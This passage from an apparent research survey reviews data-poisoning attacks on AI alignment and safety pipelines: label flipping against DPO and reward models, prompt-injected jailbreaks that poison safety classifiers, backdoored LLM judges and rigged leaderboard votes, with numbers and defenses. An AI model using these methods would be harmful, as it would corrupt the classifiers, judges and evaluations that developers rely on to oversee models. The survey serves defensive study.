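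The attack also depends on the encoder, the part of the system that turns pictures into numbers. The team designed the collisions with CLIP and tested them on a reward model that used CLIP without retraining it. A developer who used a different encoder, or retrained CLIP along with the rest of the reward model, would probably be less vulnerable. Developers often use public encoders unchanged because it saves a lot of computation, so an attacker could reasonably guess which one to target.

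The team used standard formulas to measure how closely the altered pictures matched the originals, and judged the changes imperceptible to people. Annotators would not have the originals for comparison, so they might miss a faint flaw. But the attack works only if annotators prefer the altered picture, so it would fail if a flaw made the picture look worse.

As a defense, Duan and colleagues suggest comparing the reward model's scores with those from independent models. A picture that one encoder represents as a bare-faced man and another as a man with glasses would be worth investigating. Text is harder to attack this way because an attacker can't change a word imperceptibly, although two differently worded answers may still produce similar numbers.

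### Finding the fewest labels to flip

Wu and colleagues' methods find good attacks but can't show whether another attack would work with fewer changes to the data. Two later studies approached that question mathematically, both using a simplified model in which software describes each answer by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and training only sets each feature's weight.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the policy is to write it than the original model was, scaled by a constant, β. The loss is otherwise the same as for a Bradley-Terry reward model, so a wrong label does similar harm.

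The effect of a flip turns out to be easy to predict. Training pushes on the gap between two scores with a strength equal to the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer, as judged by the label. With A two points ahead, at 88%, a label for A pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.12, and a label for B pushes it down with a strength of 0.88. Flipping the label therefore changes the push by 0.12 + 0.88 = 1. If the scores were equal, the push would change from 0.5 up to 0.5 down, and the difference would again be 1. This holds for any gap d, because

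sigmoid(d) + sigmoid(−d) = 1

A push on the gap becomes a push on the weights. When the features are fixed, the weights that favour A over B are always the same ones, namely those on which the two answers' features differ. So in the simplified form of DPO, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by

β × (features of the preferred answer − features of the rejected answer)

where "preferred" refers to the original label. The shift is the same at the start of training as at the end. An attacker can calculate it once for every pair and then add up the shifts for any set of flips. If g is the gradient that the honest data would produce at the weights the attacker wants, training will settle at those weights when the shifts add up to −g.

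Choosing which labels to alter is then like finding a few numbers in a long list that add up to a given total, except that each entry is itself a list of numbers. No known method solves every such problem quickly. Yang and colleagues propose a slower method that looks for the smallest possible set of labels and a faster one that repeatedly picks the label whose shift best fits the remaining distance.

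Defenders can use the same mathematics to bound what an attacker can do with a given number of flips. Under the paper's assumptions, one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β, so an exact attack requires at least |g|/(2β) flips, where |g| is the length of g. This minimum grows as the attacker's goal gets further from what the honest data supports. The paper also gives conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. They are easiest to meet when individual shifts are small and point in different directions, so that a few flips can't reinforce one another. In a dataset full of near-copies, flips can reinforce one another, which fits the result on harmful answers.

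The experiments were small. The team chose a set of labels to flip, calculated the weights that those flips would produce, and checked whether its methods could recover the set. On 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both methods identified all seven flips. The faster one took about a seventh of a millisecond and the slower one about 0.7 seconds. The team also tested the faster method with ten flips among 401 pairs. Each test had a solution by design, but a real attacker starts with a goal, and there may be no set of labels in the dataset that achieves it.

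A later paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), uses the faster method to test defenses. It notes that a fixed number of flips may not be enough to reach the full target, so its attack also includes targets that are 90%, 80% or less of the way from the original model to the full target.

### Removing unnecessary flips

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) examines how few preference labels an attacker needs to flip to produce a chosen reward model. When the model's features are fixed, its trained weights depend on the labels only through one total per feature. If a dataset has far more pairs than features, many different sets of labels give the same totals and therefore the same reward model, so the attacker can look for the set that requires the fewest flips.

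If an attack flips one pair's label from A to B and another's from B to A, and both pairs have the same difference in features, the flips cancel and the attacker can leave both labels alone. Most redundancy is less obvious and involves many labels at once. To find it efficiently, the team lets each label take any value between 0 and 1, as if it were the share of annotators who prefer A. Finding the smallest total change then becomes a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably. The team then rounds the results to labels that real annotators could give.

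This procedure can remove flips from any existing label-flipping attack. The team tried it on RankPoison, which the paper calls RLHFPoison, an earlier attack that flips labels to make a policy's answers longer. The original attack flipped 5% of the labels. The table shows how many flips the procedure removed and how much longer the answers were than those of a policy trained on clean data. The number of pairs per feature follows from the dataset and model sizes in the paper.

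| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Reduction in flips | Added length, original attack | Added length, trimmed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
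| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The savings grow steadily with the number of pairs per feature, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 pairs, the models had more features than training pairs, and the procedure saved nothing. At the same poisoning rate, extra pairs give an attacker more ways to reach the same result, so a larger dataset is not automatically safer.

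The trimmed attack is not always as strong. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, it used 30% fewer flips but had half the effect. The declines for the two Llama models on that dataset could be due to chance, given how much their results varied between runs. The reduction in flips is also modest. The original attack flips about 8,000 of HH-RLHF's 160,800 labels, and the best trimmed version still flips about 5,600. Answer length is a trait of every pair, so the attacker must outweigh a lot of honest evidence, as in the 40,000-pair example.

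Kusaka and colleagues also derive a minimum number of labels that an attacker must change to produce each target reward model. A developer who knows how many labels came from untrusted annotators can use this minimum to identify reward models that those annotators could not have produced. In this theory, manipulating a model with richer features requires changing at least as many labels, provided that its features stay fixed.

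Few modern reward models meet that condition, because developers usually train the whole network, which changes its features. Yang and colleagues show that each flip still has an exact effect at any given moment in training, but the effect depends on the current weights, so an attacker can't add up the shifts in advance. With a separate reward model, the attacker must also predict how the later training of the policy will respond to the altered scores. Kusaka and colleagues trained whole language models in their tests, using the features from before training as an approximation, and the method could still reduce the number of flips, as the table shows. Their worst-case calculation for changing features allows attacks with far fewer flips, but they consider it too conservative, since training would have to arrive at one particular set of features that may not exist.

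Both studies also assume an attacker with more access than most annotators have. The attacker knows the features of every pair and can flip any label in the dataset. An insider who can edit the finished file has nearly this much access, especially if the developer builds on a public model. A contractor who labels a few thousand assigned pairs could flip labels only on those pairs.

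## What altered moderation data does to a safety classifier

Poisoned training data can make a safety classifier flag harmless text, which makes the classifier unusable or cuts users off from one subject or company. Security researchers call this an availability attack. Poisoned data can also make the classifier pass harmful text, which they call an integrity attack.

Users complain about false alarms, so an operator will probably hear about a classifier that blocks a large share of ordinary requests. Blocking one small company's name affects few people, and they may assume the classifier is set to be cautious. Harmful text that gets through causes even fewer complaints, because the person who obtained it has no reason to report it.

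A strict classifier can block a whole subject without any poisoning, as Fable 5's classifier did with biology at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. A classifier poisoned to block biology would have looked much the same to users.

Both kinds of attack are older than modern language models. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), a review, describes experiments from 2004 in which adding random words to spam misled the filter SpamBayes but not another filter, CRM114. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, studied an attacker who could only add emails labeled as spam. They filled these emails with ordinary words so that SpamBayes would learn to treat the words as signs of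 spam. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. But the attack emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained about six times as much text as all the other mail. A narrower attack used words likely to appear in one expected email, such as a competitor's bid. Miller, Hu and colleagues, in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018), proposed a way to separate such emails from ordinary spam during training. By 2023, researchers were studying neural networks. *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) applied backdoors to spam filters, and *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that teaching a model to associate a name with praise also made it label toxic texts containing that name "not toxic". *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*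 (2024) still described poisoning as contributing "large amounts of data".

### How false alarms can lead to missed attacks

Operators accept very few false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues write that a refusal rate of 0.38% and a 23% increase in computation limited the usefulness of Anthropic's earlier classifiers. If poisoning causes more false alarms than an operator will accept, the quickest remedy is to raise the threshold, but this lets through harmful requests that score just below the new threshold.

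Suppose an operator lets the classifier block at most 1% of harmless requests, and poisoning makes harmless questions about one subject score as high as harmful requests. If that subject makes up 5% of harmless traffic, the operator has to raise the threshold until the classifier blocks only a fifth of those questions. Harmful requests have the same spread of scores, so the classifier catches only a fifth of them too. The table repeats the calculation for other subjects, assuming for simplicity that the classifier made no mistakes before the attack.

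| Subject's share of harmless traffic | Harmless requests blocked at the old threshold | Harmful requests caught once the operator restores the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% (no change needed) |
| 2% | 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 5% |

An attack that makes a classifier block harmless text about a common subject can cause enough false positives that operators raise the threshold for blocking, which weakens the classifier's protection against everything else. If the subject is rare, the false positives don't prompt that change, and the classifier can keep blocking harmless text about it.

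Nelson and colleagues saw a similar effect in SpamBayes, which sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. They tried to counter their own attack by recalculating the filter's thresholds from its training data. SpamBayes then stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it classified almost all real spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the mailbox.

Poisoned data can also lead developers to loosen a classifier's threshold unintentionally. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) retrains a classifier, then resets its threshold so that it refuses the same share of requests as before, which guards against excessive blocking. But if poisoning has raised the scores of the harmless prompts used for this adjustment, the new threshold will be higher and will let more attacks through.

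Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and can make this margin larger or smaller. It can also retrain a classifier to recognize harmless requests better, as it did for biology. Retraining is the better remedy for poisoning if the new data is clean, because it can lower the scores of harmless questions without lowering those of harmful ones. But it is slower, and Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for its biology classifier.

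### How rapid response works

Developers can't foresee every jailbreak, so some use a method called rapid response to block new ones soon after they appear. Peng and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The developer finds a jailbreak that worked, for example by reviewing a model's past answers.
2. A language model writes many variants of it, which use the same technique to ask for other harmful things.
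3. The developer labels all the variants as unsafe, adds a similar number of harmless prompts, and fine-tunes the classifier on the mixture.
4. The developer resets the threshold.

The team tested this on six types of jailbreak, with up to 1,000 variants of each. After seeing one example per type, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same types by 99.6%, and of modified versions by 93.6%. Much of the improvement came from the variants. Without them, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% when the team used as many variants as possible.

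Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a larger test, with about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break the company's classifiers. Training on variants of the earlier half of the prompts reduced the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Producing a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one to two hours, although deployment could take days. A developer retraining this fast would have little time to read the new training data.

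Outsiders supply some of the original jailbreaks. At the time of that report, Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for jailbreaks that worked on a wide range of questions about dangerous weapons. In 2026, it opened another program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. An attacker could submit a manipulated jailbreak to such a program, or use one on the model and wait for the developer to find it.

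Retraining on honest reports can also cause false alarms. In Anthropic's test, the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. In June 2026, a report from Amazon researchers led Anthropic to retrain one of Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the new version blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Earlier that month, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it adapted its classifiers to new threats. Operators who expect such side effects may not suspect poisoning when false alarms rise after an update.

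The model that writes the variants also makes accidental mistakes. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, it was supposed to write a jailbreak requesting bomb-making instructions, but instead wrote a request for instructions on building a community warning device from household items. If nobody removes such failures, the classifier learns to treat harmless requests as unsafe.

### How 18 jailbreaks can poison 1% of the data

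*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit the second step. The developer labels everything the variant writer produces as unsafe, so the attacker has no control over the labels. But a language model may follow instructions hidden in the text it is given to process, a weakness known as prompt injection. The team hid instructions in jailbreaks so that the variant writer produced harmless text of the attacker's choosing. This text then entered the training set labeled "unsafe".

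Checking that each submission is a real jailbreak does not filter out the manipulated ones. A language model classified 97% of the manipulated jailbreaks as harmful, compared with 90% of the ordinary ones.

The team attacked Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta, and used several of Google's Gemini models to write the variants. GPT and Claude models refused to write them. The training set contained 3,000 variants and 3,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. The variants came from 900 original jailbreaks, and each of three techniques accounted for 300 originals and 1,000 variants. In the main experiments, the attacker could manipulate only jailbreaks made with PAIR, a technique in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until another model complies.

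Each original produced 1,000/300, or about 3.33, variants on average. One percent of the training set is 60 samples, so the number of manipulated jailbreaks needed was

60 / 3.33 = 18

The pipeline used each original three or four times, so 18 originals could produce 54 to 72 poisoned samples. The actual number was lower because the variant writer did not always follow the hidden instructions.

Turning the original jailbreaks into variants gave the attacker more samples but not a larger share of the unsafe examples. The 18 manipulated jailbreaks were 2% of the 900 originals, and the 60 samples were 2% of the 3,000 variants. An attacker has much more influence when the developer has few originals. With one example for each of six jailbreak types, as in Peng and colleagues' test, a single manipulated jailbreak could supply up to 1,000 of about 12,000 training samples, or 8%. Developers can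 reduce this risk by limiting how many variants they take from any one report.

It is unclear whether 60 poisoned samples would be enough in a much larger training set, although a 2025 study by Anthropic and several partners suggests that the number of poisoned samples can matter more than their share of the data. Huang and colleagues trained the poisoned classifiers until they recognised at least 90% of the validation examples for every jailbreak technique, so the classifiers looked sound by one ordinary measure.

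### False alarms about a format, subject or name

To cause false alarms, the team made the harmless texts in the unsafe class share a feature, such as a format, a subject or a name. The classifier learned to treat that feature as a sign of harm. The table shows the results at a poisoning rate of 1% for questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Without poisoning, the classifier flagged almost none of these questions. JSON, HTML and YAML are ways of structuring text for computers.

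| Target of the attack | Harmless questions flagged in the target category | Harmless questions flagged elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice format | 100% | 0–23%, depending on the format |
| JSON | 100% | 0.1–8% |
| HTML | 100% | Less than 0.3% |
| YAML | 100% | Less than 0.3% |
| Plain text | 91% | 0–2% |
| Professional law | 98% | 4.7% on average for the five subject attacks |
| Econometrics | 96% | As above |
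| International law | 75% | As above |
| Machine learning | 73% | As above |
| High school biology | 47% | As above |

Most format attacks had little effect on other formats, though poisoning the multiple-choice format also made the classifier block more than a fifth of plain-text and YAML questions. The classifier blocked the targeted formats at similar rates on GPQA, a separate set of graduate-level science questions, so it had learned to recognise the formats and not just the MMLU questions. Subjects have less distinct boundaries than formats, and the attack on econometrics spread to related subjects, including machine learning.

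Attacks on product names also worked, but how much they affected questions about other products depended on the training setup. In one setup, an attack on "ChatGPT" made the classifier flag 95% of harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT, but fewer than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini. With smaller training batches, an attack on "Gemini" made it flag 98% of harmless questions about Gemini, but also 47% of those about Claude and 56% of those about ChatGPT. An attacker could use the same method to stop a chatbot from answering questions about a competitor.

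Hidden instructions (prompt injection) caused most of the effect. When the team added a product name to jailbreaks without these instructions, the classifier flagged only 6% to 9.5% of harmless questions that mentioned the product name.

The team also tried to make the classifier flag ordinary requests in general, but the paper's figures for this attack are hard to reconcile. Its introduction reports false positive rates of up to 88% with 1% of the data poisoned, while the caption to its results gives 39–50% with 5% poisoned. Even the lower figures would make a classifier unusable; the unpoisoned version flagged at most 3.2% of the same requests. In another test, the poisoned classifier flagged every request in a set of real programming tasks but no general chatbot prompts.

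Huang and colleagues argue that widespread false alarms could force a defender to raise the threshold and miss more jailbreaks. They did not measure this effect, and they separately tested attacks that cause missed jailbreaks.

### When a missing concept becomes a sign of safety

An attacker who can add text only to the unsafe class can still teach a classifier to treat some harmful requests as safe. In what Huang and colleagues call an Omission Attack, they chose a concept, took harmless prompts that contained it, removed the concept, and used prompt injection to put the remaining text into the unsafe class. After training, the classifier passed many harmful requests to which the team had added the concept.

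| Concept | General harmful requests passed as safe | Jailbreaks passed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Help with generative-AI tools | 96% | 74% of PAIR jailbreaks, in a version that manipulated a different type of jailbreak |
| Harry Potter | 87% | 55% of PAIR jailbreaks |
| A request for human-like writing | 73% | Between 0% and 66%, depending on the technique |

All these results are for a poisoning rate of 1%. An unpoisoned classifier let through 6% of the general harmful requests with Harry Potter references and none of the PAIR jailbreaks rewritten around that theme. The general test had only 100 harmful requests, so its rates could be off by several percentage points. The attack also worked with new wording. The poisoned classifier let through 98% of the general harmful requests when the added text mentioned a different AI tool, absent from the attacker's training examples, and 98% when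 it was a longer request for human-like writing.

A missing concept could have this effect if, for example, "Write a birthday poem about Harry Potter" were in the harmless class and "Write a birthday poem" were in the unsafe class. Only Harry Potter distinguishes the two, so a classifier could fit both labels by treating Harry Potter as a sign of safety. Many innocent topics never appear among the unsafe examples in a clean dataset either, but this does less damage because those examples differ from harmless ones in other ways. The classifier can learn to recognise the harmful request or the style of the jailbreak instead.

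Huang and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. The concepts were puzzlingly rare in the harmless training data. At most three conversations mentioned Harry Potter, and the phrase used to represent human-like writing appeared only eight times. The team suggests that the classifier had already learned to associate such concepts with harmless text during its earlier training on a large body of writing.

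Two further tests suggest that the classifier had learned a concept and not just a list of words. The poisoned classifier missed 14.7% of PAIR jailbreaks when only the names of Harry Potter characters were inserted, and 55.3% when a language model rewrote the jailbreaks around the theme.

The other test examined the classifier's internal calculations. At each layer, or stage of processing, the team compared the average internal state for unsafe prompts with the average for safe ones. The difference gave them a scale from safe to unsafe for placing any prompt. Harmful prompts normally fell on the unsafe side, but adding the missing concept moved them towards the safe side from about the 30th layer onwards. Random text of the same length did not have this effect, so the added length was not the cause.

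The effect does not require a variant writer. When the team put the altered samples directly into the training set, the classifier let through 62–63% of general harmful requests and 94–100% of jailbreaks. Direct poisoning also worked on Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller Meta classifier. Protecting the variant writer from prompt injection would therefore not stop an insider who can edit the dataset.

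Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest false-alarm attacks depend on successful prompt injection. When they used a variant writer trained to resist it, one attack's false positive rate fell from 98% to zero, though they expect more sophisticated attacks to overcome such defenses. They ran most of their experiments with one classifier and one family of variant writers, so other systems may respond differently. The Omission Attack is weaker when the concept is hard to express briefly or does not fit the harmful request, and it fails if the variant writer puts the concept back into the unsafe examples.

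### Checking the balance between safe and unsafe examples

Given these results, curators can check the data before training by counting how often each feature appears in the safe and unsafe examples, then inspecting the features with the most uneven counts. The features should include names, subjects, formats and common phrases. A word search will miss some themes, so a language model can help label them.

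An attack that causes false alarms leaves too many examples with a particular feature in the unsafe class. Suppose that 60 of 3,000 unsafe examples are multiple-choice questions, compared with 5 of 3,000 harmless ones. A ratio of 12 to 1 is suspicious for a format with no obvious connection to harm. Reading a few of the 60 examples would show that they are ordinary exam questions with the wrong label.

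An Omission Attack is harder to find this way, because the curator has to notice what the unsafe class lacks. If a concept appears in three examples and the classes are the same size, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three will be in the harmless class, so a count of three to zero is weak evidence of an attack. A count of eight to zero would occur by chance only once in 256 times, but a curator who checks 10,000 features that each appear eight times should expect about 39 such counts without any attack. Many innocent topics will also be missing from the unsafe class because harmful requests rarely mention them.

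It helps to look for examples labeled unsafe that don't ask for anything harmful, since both kinds of attack put harmless text into the unsafe class. Curators can also correct an imbalance by adding harmful examples that contain a missing concept, or harmless examples that contain a feature overrepresented in the unsafe class. The pipeline Bowers and colleagues used already adds harmless examples that contain pathogen names and laboratory terms.

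Huang and colleagues did not test this kind of balancing. They doubt that adding more harmless data would be enough on its own, because their attack on general requests succeeded even though half of the training set was harmless prompts from the source the attacker imitated.

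## Poisoned LLM judges and manipulated evaluation sets

An evaluation can mislead developers if someone has poisoned the judge that grades the answers or altered the questions, labels or votes that make up the test. Developers can expose a poisoned judge by having people grade the same answers. A manipulated evaluation set is harder to notice because developers use it to tell good judges from bad ones.

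### Teaching a judge to favour one model

*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who enters a model in an evaluation and can also alter the judge's training data. The attacker trains the entered model to put a trigger in every answer, and teaches the judge to give the top score to any answer that contains the trigger.

The judge was Mistral 7B, an open language model, which the team fine-tuned on 100,000 graded answers with scores from 1 to 5. The attacker's model answered 80 questions from MT-Bench, a standard test for chatbots. The team compared three levels of access to the judge's data:

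- **Minimal access.** The attacker controls the text of some examples but not their scores, like the owner of a web page. The team added the trigger only to answers that already had a 5, so every label was correct.
- **Partial access.** The attacker controls the text and scores of randomly chosen examples, like a malicious annotator. The team added the trigger and changed the scores to 5.
- **Full access.** The attacker also chooses which examples to poison. The team picked answers that had scored less than 5, so every poisoned sample had a false score.

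The table shows the results at a poisoning rate of 10% for three kinds of trigger.

| Access | Top scores, rare word | Top scores, writing style | Top scores, sentence structure | Mean score before and after, rare word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1.25% | 0% | 0% | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| Partial | 25% | 85% | 10% | 1.4 to 3.0 |
| Full | 93.8% | 62.5% | 87.5% | 1.5 to 4.9 |

Before poisoning, the judge gave none of the rare-word answers a 5. GPT-4o-mini, a separate model, scored the same answers about 1.6 on average, so they did not deserve their new scores. With 80 questions, 1.25% is a single answer. Minimal access still raised the mean score by a full point with the rare word, but the mean fell slightly with the other two triggers.

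More access usually helped the attacker, but the writing-style trigger worked better with partial access than with full access. The dataset has equal numbers of each score, so about 80% of randomly chosen examples received a false label under partial access, compared with 100% under full access. That difference seems too small to explain a jump from 25% to 94%, so the exact percentages probably depend heavily on the details of training.

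With full access, poisoning 1% of the examples (about 1,000) raised the mean score from about 1.4 to 4.6, and the judge gave 81% of the answers a 5. The paper's appendix reports slightly different figures for this experiment, with the mean rising from 2.0 to 4.5 and 76% of the answers getting a 5.

The paper's main text and appendix differ more seriously on clean accuracy, which Tong and colleagues measured as how often the judge gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini. In the main text, it drops by about five percentage points at the 1% rate, but in the appendix it falls from 45% to 22.5%. A developer tracking this measure could easily miss the smaller drop but would probably investigate the larger one.

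Judges that pick the better of two answers were harder to poison. When the trigger was the rare word and the attacker had full access, such a judge chose the attacker's answer 95% of the time, up from 22.5%. Partial access gave the attacker no advantage, and the other two triggers failed at every level of access.

With full access, the trigger also worked when placed in the instruction (60% top scores) or the written scoring criteria (67.5%), so reviewers need to check every field of a judge's training examples, not just the answer.

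This attack requires a judge trained on graded examples. A developer who gives a general-purpose model written grading instructions has no such dataset to protect, but still depends on the data the model's maker used. The judges in these tests were small. Averaging the main judge's weights with those of another judge removed its rare-word backdoor.

### The same attack on a safety classifier and a search tool

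Tong and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the training data of a one-billion-parameter safety classifier. The attack success rate, here the share of harmful prompts that the classifier labeled safe, rose by about 38 percentage points, from 45.0% to 82.9%. Elsewhere the paper gives the final figure as 83%, 83.9% or 89%. Clean accuracy stayed at 92.7%, so an ordinary test would have shown no change.

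The effect was larger on a reranker, a judge that sorts search results before a chatbot reads them. After the team put a trigger in 20,000 of the reranker's 200,000 training passages, it ranked the attacker's document first for 96.9% of queries, up from 0.7%.

### How a bad evaluation set misleads developers

Honest labels on similar examples can outweigh a few false ones in a training set, but every label in an evaluation set counts in full toward the score developers use to choose between judges.

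Suppose an evaluation set has 2,000 examples, 40 of them about one dangerous subject. A sound judge classifies 95% of the examples correctly. A poisoned judge is equally accurate on other subjects but rates all 40 dangerous examples as harmless. An attacker then flips the labels on those 40.

| Labels in the evaluation set | Sound judge's accuracy | Poisoned judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 95.0% | 93.1% |
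| 40 of 2,000 flipped | 93.2% | 95.1% |

The attacker has made the poisoned judge look like the better one by changing 2% of the labels. If the developers later repair the judge, its accuracy will appear to fall, and they may undo the repair. The same error will affect every judge they test until someone corrects the labels.

Manipulated examples can also produce the wrong threshold. Bowers and colleagues' test allowed 1% false positives on 5,000 harmless questions, so 50 questions could score above the threshold. An attacker could replace 50 of the questions with harmful ones that the classifier scores higher than any of the remaining harmless ones. These would account for all 50 allowed false positives, and the threshold would rise until the classifier flagged none of the harmless questions. The measured false positive rate would still be 1%, but the classifier would miss many more harmful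 requests.

The third problem is that the supposedly clean data used to defend against poisoning may itself be poisoned. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) points out that most defenses need a small set of clean examples to start from. For instance, a defender might train a model on the clean set and flag any training sample whose label is unlikely under that model. If the clean set contains the same kind of poison, the model learns it too, and the poisoned samples look normal. Some repair methods continue training a judge on clean data, so a poisoned set could reinforce the backdoor they are meant to remove. Three years later, Tong and colleagues still called the assumption of clean data a strong one.

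Defenders who have no clean set can try to extract one. Meta-Sift, a method proposed in a 2022 paper, relies on the observation that a model trained only on clean data makes large errors on poisoned samples. It searches for a subset that fits this pattern, which takes only two passes through the data and a few minutes. It can select about 5% of a dataset with high confidence, or 2,000 examples out of 40,000, but becomes less precise when selecting more. Existing defenses worked about as well with these examples as with randomly chosen clean ones.

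This approach is harder to apply to preference data, because even a sound reward model mispredicts many honest labels. A subset chosen for small errors would probably contain too many easy examples to be a good test. The paper leaves open whether an attacker who knows about Meta-Sift could get poisoned samples past it.

### Manipulating votes on a public leaderboard

Some evaluation sets consist of votes from the public. The best known is Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena). A user enters a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer anonymously, and the user votes for the better answer. The site ranks the models by Bradley-Terry scores fitted to all the votes.

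Anonymity offers limited protection against people voting for a favourite model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written with help from the site's developers, found that a simple classifier based on word counts could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) raises the same concern about leaderboards for image generators.

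An attacker who votes only when the favoured model appears wastes most of the effort, because any one model appears in only about 1% of matches. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that votes on other matches help too. If model A is just behind model B, a vote for a weak model over B lowers B's score, and A can overtake B without being in the match. A loss to a much weaker model lowers B's score the most.

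Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested this kind of voting and two other strategies. One is to enter extra copies of a model that usually beats B but loses to A, which gives B more defeats and A more victories. This raised some models by as many as 15 places, though most gained between one and seven. The other is to submit prompts on which A does unusually well, such as prompts in a language its rivals handle badly. The attacker can then vote honestly and does not need to recognise any model. Together, the strategies raised a model by up to 45 places.

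The table compares the voting attacks. All were simulations on past votes, so none of them affected the real ranking.

| Simulation | Votes already on the leaderboard | Matches the attacker joined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* | 1.7 million | 45,000, with 696 votes | From second place to first |
| The same study | 1.7 million | 206,000, with 3,127 votes | From fifth place to first |
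| Min and colleagues, voting only for the target | About 1.5 million | 20,000 | Up 4 places on average |
| Min and colleagues, voting in every match | About 1.5 million | 20,000 | Up about 10 places on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues, voting in every match | About 100,000 | Up to 10,000 | Up 20 places at most |

The largest gain came from the smallest leaderboard, where the attacker's votes equalled about 10% of the existing total. The same number of votes would have less effect on a leaderboard with millions. The models in Min and colleagues' main test also started around 92nd place, and a model near the top is usually harder to move.

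Someone who can edit the stored votes needs far fewer changes. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the top model in a public set of 57,477 Arena votes by flipping three of them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) did the same by deleting two, so even a filter meant to remove bad votes could change which model ranks first.

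Both methods search the whole dataset for the most influential votes, so these results do not show that three random errors would change the ranking. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that random changes had almost no effect. The top two models were also nearly tied, and putting a new leader ahead by more than the statistical uncertainty took about 13 times as many changes on average. Developers can guard against the smallest manipulations by treating models with overlapping uncertainty ranges as tied.

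### Countermeasures on the leaderboard

By January 2025, the operators were using bot protection, limits on how often people could vote, and checks for malicious users. They also discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name, and were adding logins and reCAPTCHA. At that time they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

These measures are meant to make attacks expensive, since an attacker with enough money could hire real people to vote. Without them, the main cost in the 2025 simulation was about $440 to train the classifier that recognises models. The study estimates that rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per prompt, because the attacker would have to train a new classifier for each prompt. Moving a model from fifth place to first would then cost roughly $450,000. That estimate is probably too high, because Min and colleagues trained a single classifier that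 distinguished 25 models with 79% accuracy on prompts it had not seen before.

Operators can also compare each user's votes with past votes. This catches attackers who vote at random when their favoured model is absent, but not those who consult the public ranking and vote for the expected winner. Publishing slightly altered scores can expose this second group, because their votes will follow the alterations. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the published ranking less accurate. The comparison also assumes that the past votes were honest, so this defense too needs clean reference data.

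Min and colleagues tested a filter that discarded a vote when the losing model had more than a 70% chance of winning, based on past votes. The attacker's model still rose by at least six places. Such a filter also removes honest votes, because a model with a 25% chance of winning should win a quarter of the time, and it would make it difficult for an underrated model to rise.

False votes can also affect reward models, because Arena has released sets of votes that anyone can download, and developers can use each vote as a preference pair for training. Tong and colleagues calculate that 900 false votes would make up 1% of a set of 90,000. But they combine this figure with their results for an attacker with full access, whereas an ordinary voter cannot choose which votes to alter in the finished dataset. In their test of judges that compare two answers, partial access did not help the attacker.

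The prompts can bias later tests even if nobody uses the votes. Fleisig and colleagues note that if an attacker has filled a leaderboard with prompts that suit one model, any test built from those prompts will favour similar models. If a developer takes both training pairs and test pairs from the same leaderboard, a voting campaign could also distort both in the same direction, and the judge would then agree with the test because both rely on the same false votes.

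### Training data that overlaps with the test

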